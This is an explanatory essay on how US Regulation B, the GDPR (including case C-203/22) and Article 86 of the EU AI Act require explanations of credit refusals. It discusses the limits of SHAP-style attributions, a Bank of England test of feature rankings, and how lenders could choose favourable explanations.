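A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the specific principal reasons, or that she has a right to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

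A ranked list of scores comes close to what this rule requires, provided that it is faithful to the model. The ranking still depends on a baseline, and the commentary accepts more than one. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the points are as follows:

| Factor | This applicant | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
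|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 18 | 28 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant is 12 points short on income and 6 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 5 points short on income and 16 on credit history, so credit history is the main reason. For a scorecard that adds up points, these differences are the sizes of her marginal Shapley values under the two baselines, and both lists of reasons are accurate.

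For more complex models, the lender also has to show that the scores describe the model. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse vague reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate. The circular only interprets the regulation, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the agency withdrew it.

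Regulation B does not require advice on how to qualify, although many applicants will read the reasons as advice. The impossibility theorem showed that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores can be no better than guessing at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. A counterfactual such as "you would have received the loan with €10,000 more income" answers the applicant's question directly, and anyone who can query the model can check it. It may still be poor advice, because if she changes jobs to earn more, her time with her current employer drops to zero, which may make the model less likely to approve her.

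### The Bank Underground test

Lenders also use attributions internally, to check which factors drive a model. Cickovic and Serafino, of the Bank of England's model-review division, tested this use in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank staff publish their own views. They created two synthetic tables, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of features plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance. The features were independent in one table and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20.

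They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each table. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. The last two measure importance over a whole dataset. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance measures the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

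When the features were independent, the rankings of the top ten features matched the true order almost perfectly. When they were correlated, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. A lender has only one dataset, so it cannot tell whether its own ranking is one of the inaccurate ones.

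The test used tables of data, so its figures do not carry over to text or images. It also compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned. These can differ if, for example, monthly repayment is the true cause of defaults but a model relies on the correlated loan amount. An attribution that ranks loan amount first is then right about the model but counts as an error in the test. The results therefore count most strongly against using attributions to learn what causes default, and are weaker evidence that a lender's stated reasons misdescribe its model.

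Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features, such as all those about credit behaviour, and reporting one score per group. This reduces the problem of dividing attribution between near-duplicate features, but an applicant learns less from "credit behaviour" than from "two missed payments". They also recommend testing how the output responds to structured "what if" changes to the inputs. They consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too demanding and fragile for routine use.

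In 2019, women appeared to receive lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input to the model. Feature attributions score only a model's inputs, so in such a case they would give no score for gender, even if other inputs together revealed it.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, mainly those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, noted that the regulation mentions a right "to obtain an explanation" only in a recital, which is not binding in the same way as its articles. They added that the EU Court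 of Justice would have to decide what companies must provide.

In case C-203/22, a mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

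The Court suggested a counterfactual explanation, which an attribution does not provide. A score of −0.2 for payment history also does not show how the company turned the total into a refusal.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, affected people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. The right applies to most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness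 are high-risk. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients. X-ray classifiers generally come under the rules for medical devices instead, so patients have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of decisions made with them.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the GDPR is therefore likely to limit the article's practical effect. The Austrian social affairs ministry considers the article more important in its manual (Sozialministerium, 2025), because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

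Article 86 has no separate date of application, so it follows the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms the 2026 amendment left unchanged. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. In a presentation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission explained that under its proposed delay, Article 86 could already apply but would have no practical effect because no system would yet count as high-risk. The same reasoning holds for the final amendment, which delays the same classification rules.

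Under the amendment's final text (Council of the EU, 2026), high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules start to apply are covered by the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that puts a model into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design would owe no explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require one.

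| Duty | What the person can obtain | What a list of scores leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Specific principal reasons for refusal | Little, if the scores are faithful |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | How the scores led to the decision, and what would have changed it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | What staff did with the output, and any rules outside the model |

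### When the lender chooses the explanation

Under all three duties, the organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of post-hoc explanations whenever the organisation and the person affected by the decision have opposed interests. Engineers who debug their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, and to a degree so do doctors and the company that builds their diagnostic software. But a bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

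The bank can do this without lying or tampering with a method, because it can choose the explanation method, its settings and the baseline data. It can also influence the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, which separates accepted inputs from refused ones. Bordt and colleagues illustrate the choice of method with a model trained on census data about income. For the same person and prediction, four methods gave clearly different attributions over 12 features. One version of SHAP gave the first feature a large score, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth feature highest. They argue that no mathematically unique measure of a feature's contribution exists for a complicated model, so nobody could show that the bank had picked the wrong method.

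In the scorecard example, a lender could use this freedom to avoid citing a short credit history. Short histories are common among young people, so a lender that fears an age discrimination complaint might prefer to cite income. If the letter gives four reasons and three other factors already rank above both, the lender can cite income as the fourth reason and omit credit history by comparing the applicant with people near the pass mark.

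An applicant also has little chance to learn whether the bank's explanations are reliable. Bordt and colleagues compare this with trust between people, which grows when someone's explanations repeatedly prove correct when checked. An applicant who is refused once and never returns cannot check the bank's explanations repeatedly.

Regulators could remove some of lenders' freedom to choose their explanations by prescribing one attribution method and one baseline for all of them. Each lender would still design its own model, and models that make nearly the same decisions can have different attributions. Counterfactuals limit manipulation further, because anyone who runs the model on the changed input can detect a false one. But a decision may have many true counterfactuals, and the lender can report the one least damaging to itself.

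Outside testing is the more promising remedy. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that an examiner with enough access to do more could usually test the decisions directly. To look for discrimination, for example, they could submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect, or compare refusal rates between groups of similar applicants. New York's financial regulator took the second approach with the Apple Card, analysing data on nearly 400,000 applicants, and found no unlawful discrimination. No collection of individual explanations could have established this. Where society is unwilling to give users of opaque models any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to forbidding such models and requiring interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. They leave open how examiners should audit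 the opaque models that remain.

European law now provides for some outside testing. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to their systems and appoint independent auditors. This power covers AI built into the largest online platforms and some systems based on general-purpose models, but it generally leaves banks' own credit models to national authorities. Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain documentation about a high-risk system through those authorities and, if that is not enough, ask them to organise technical tests. Such a body can compare how the model treats thousands of applicants, which an applicant who complains to it cannot do with only her own letter.
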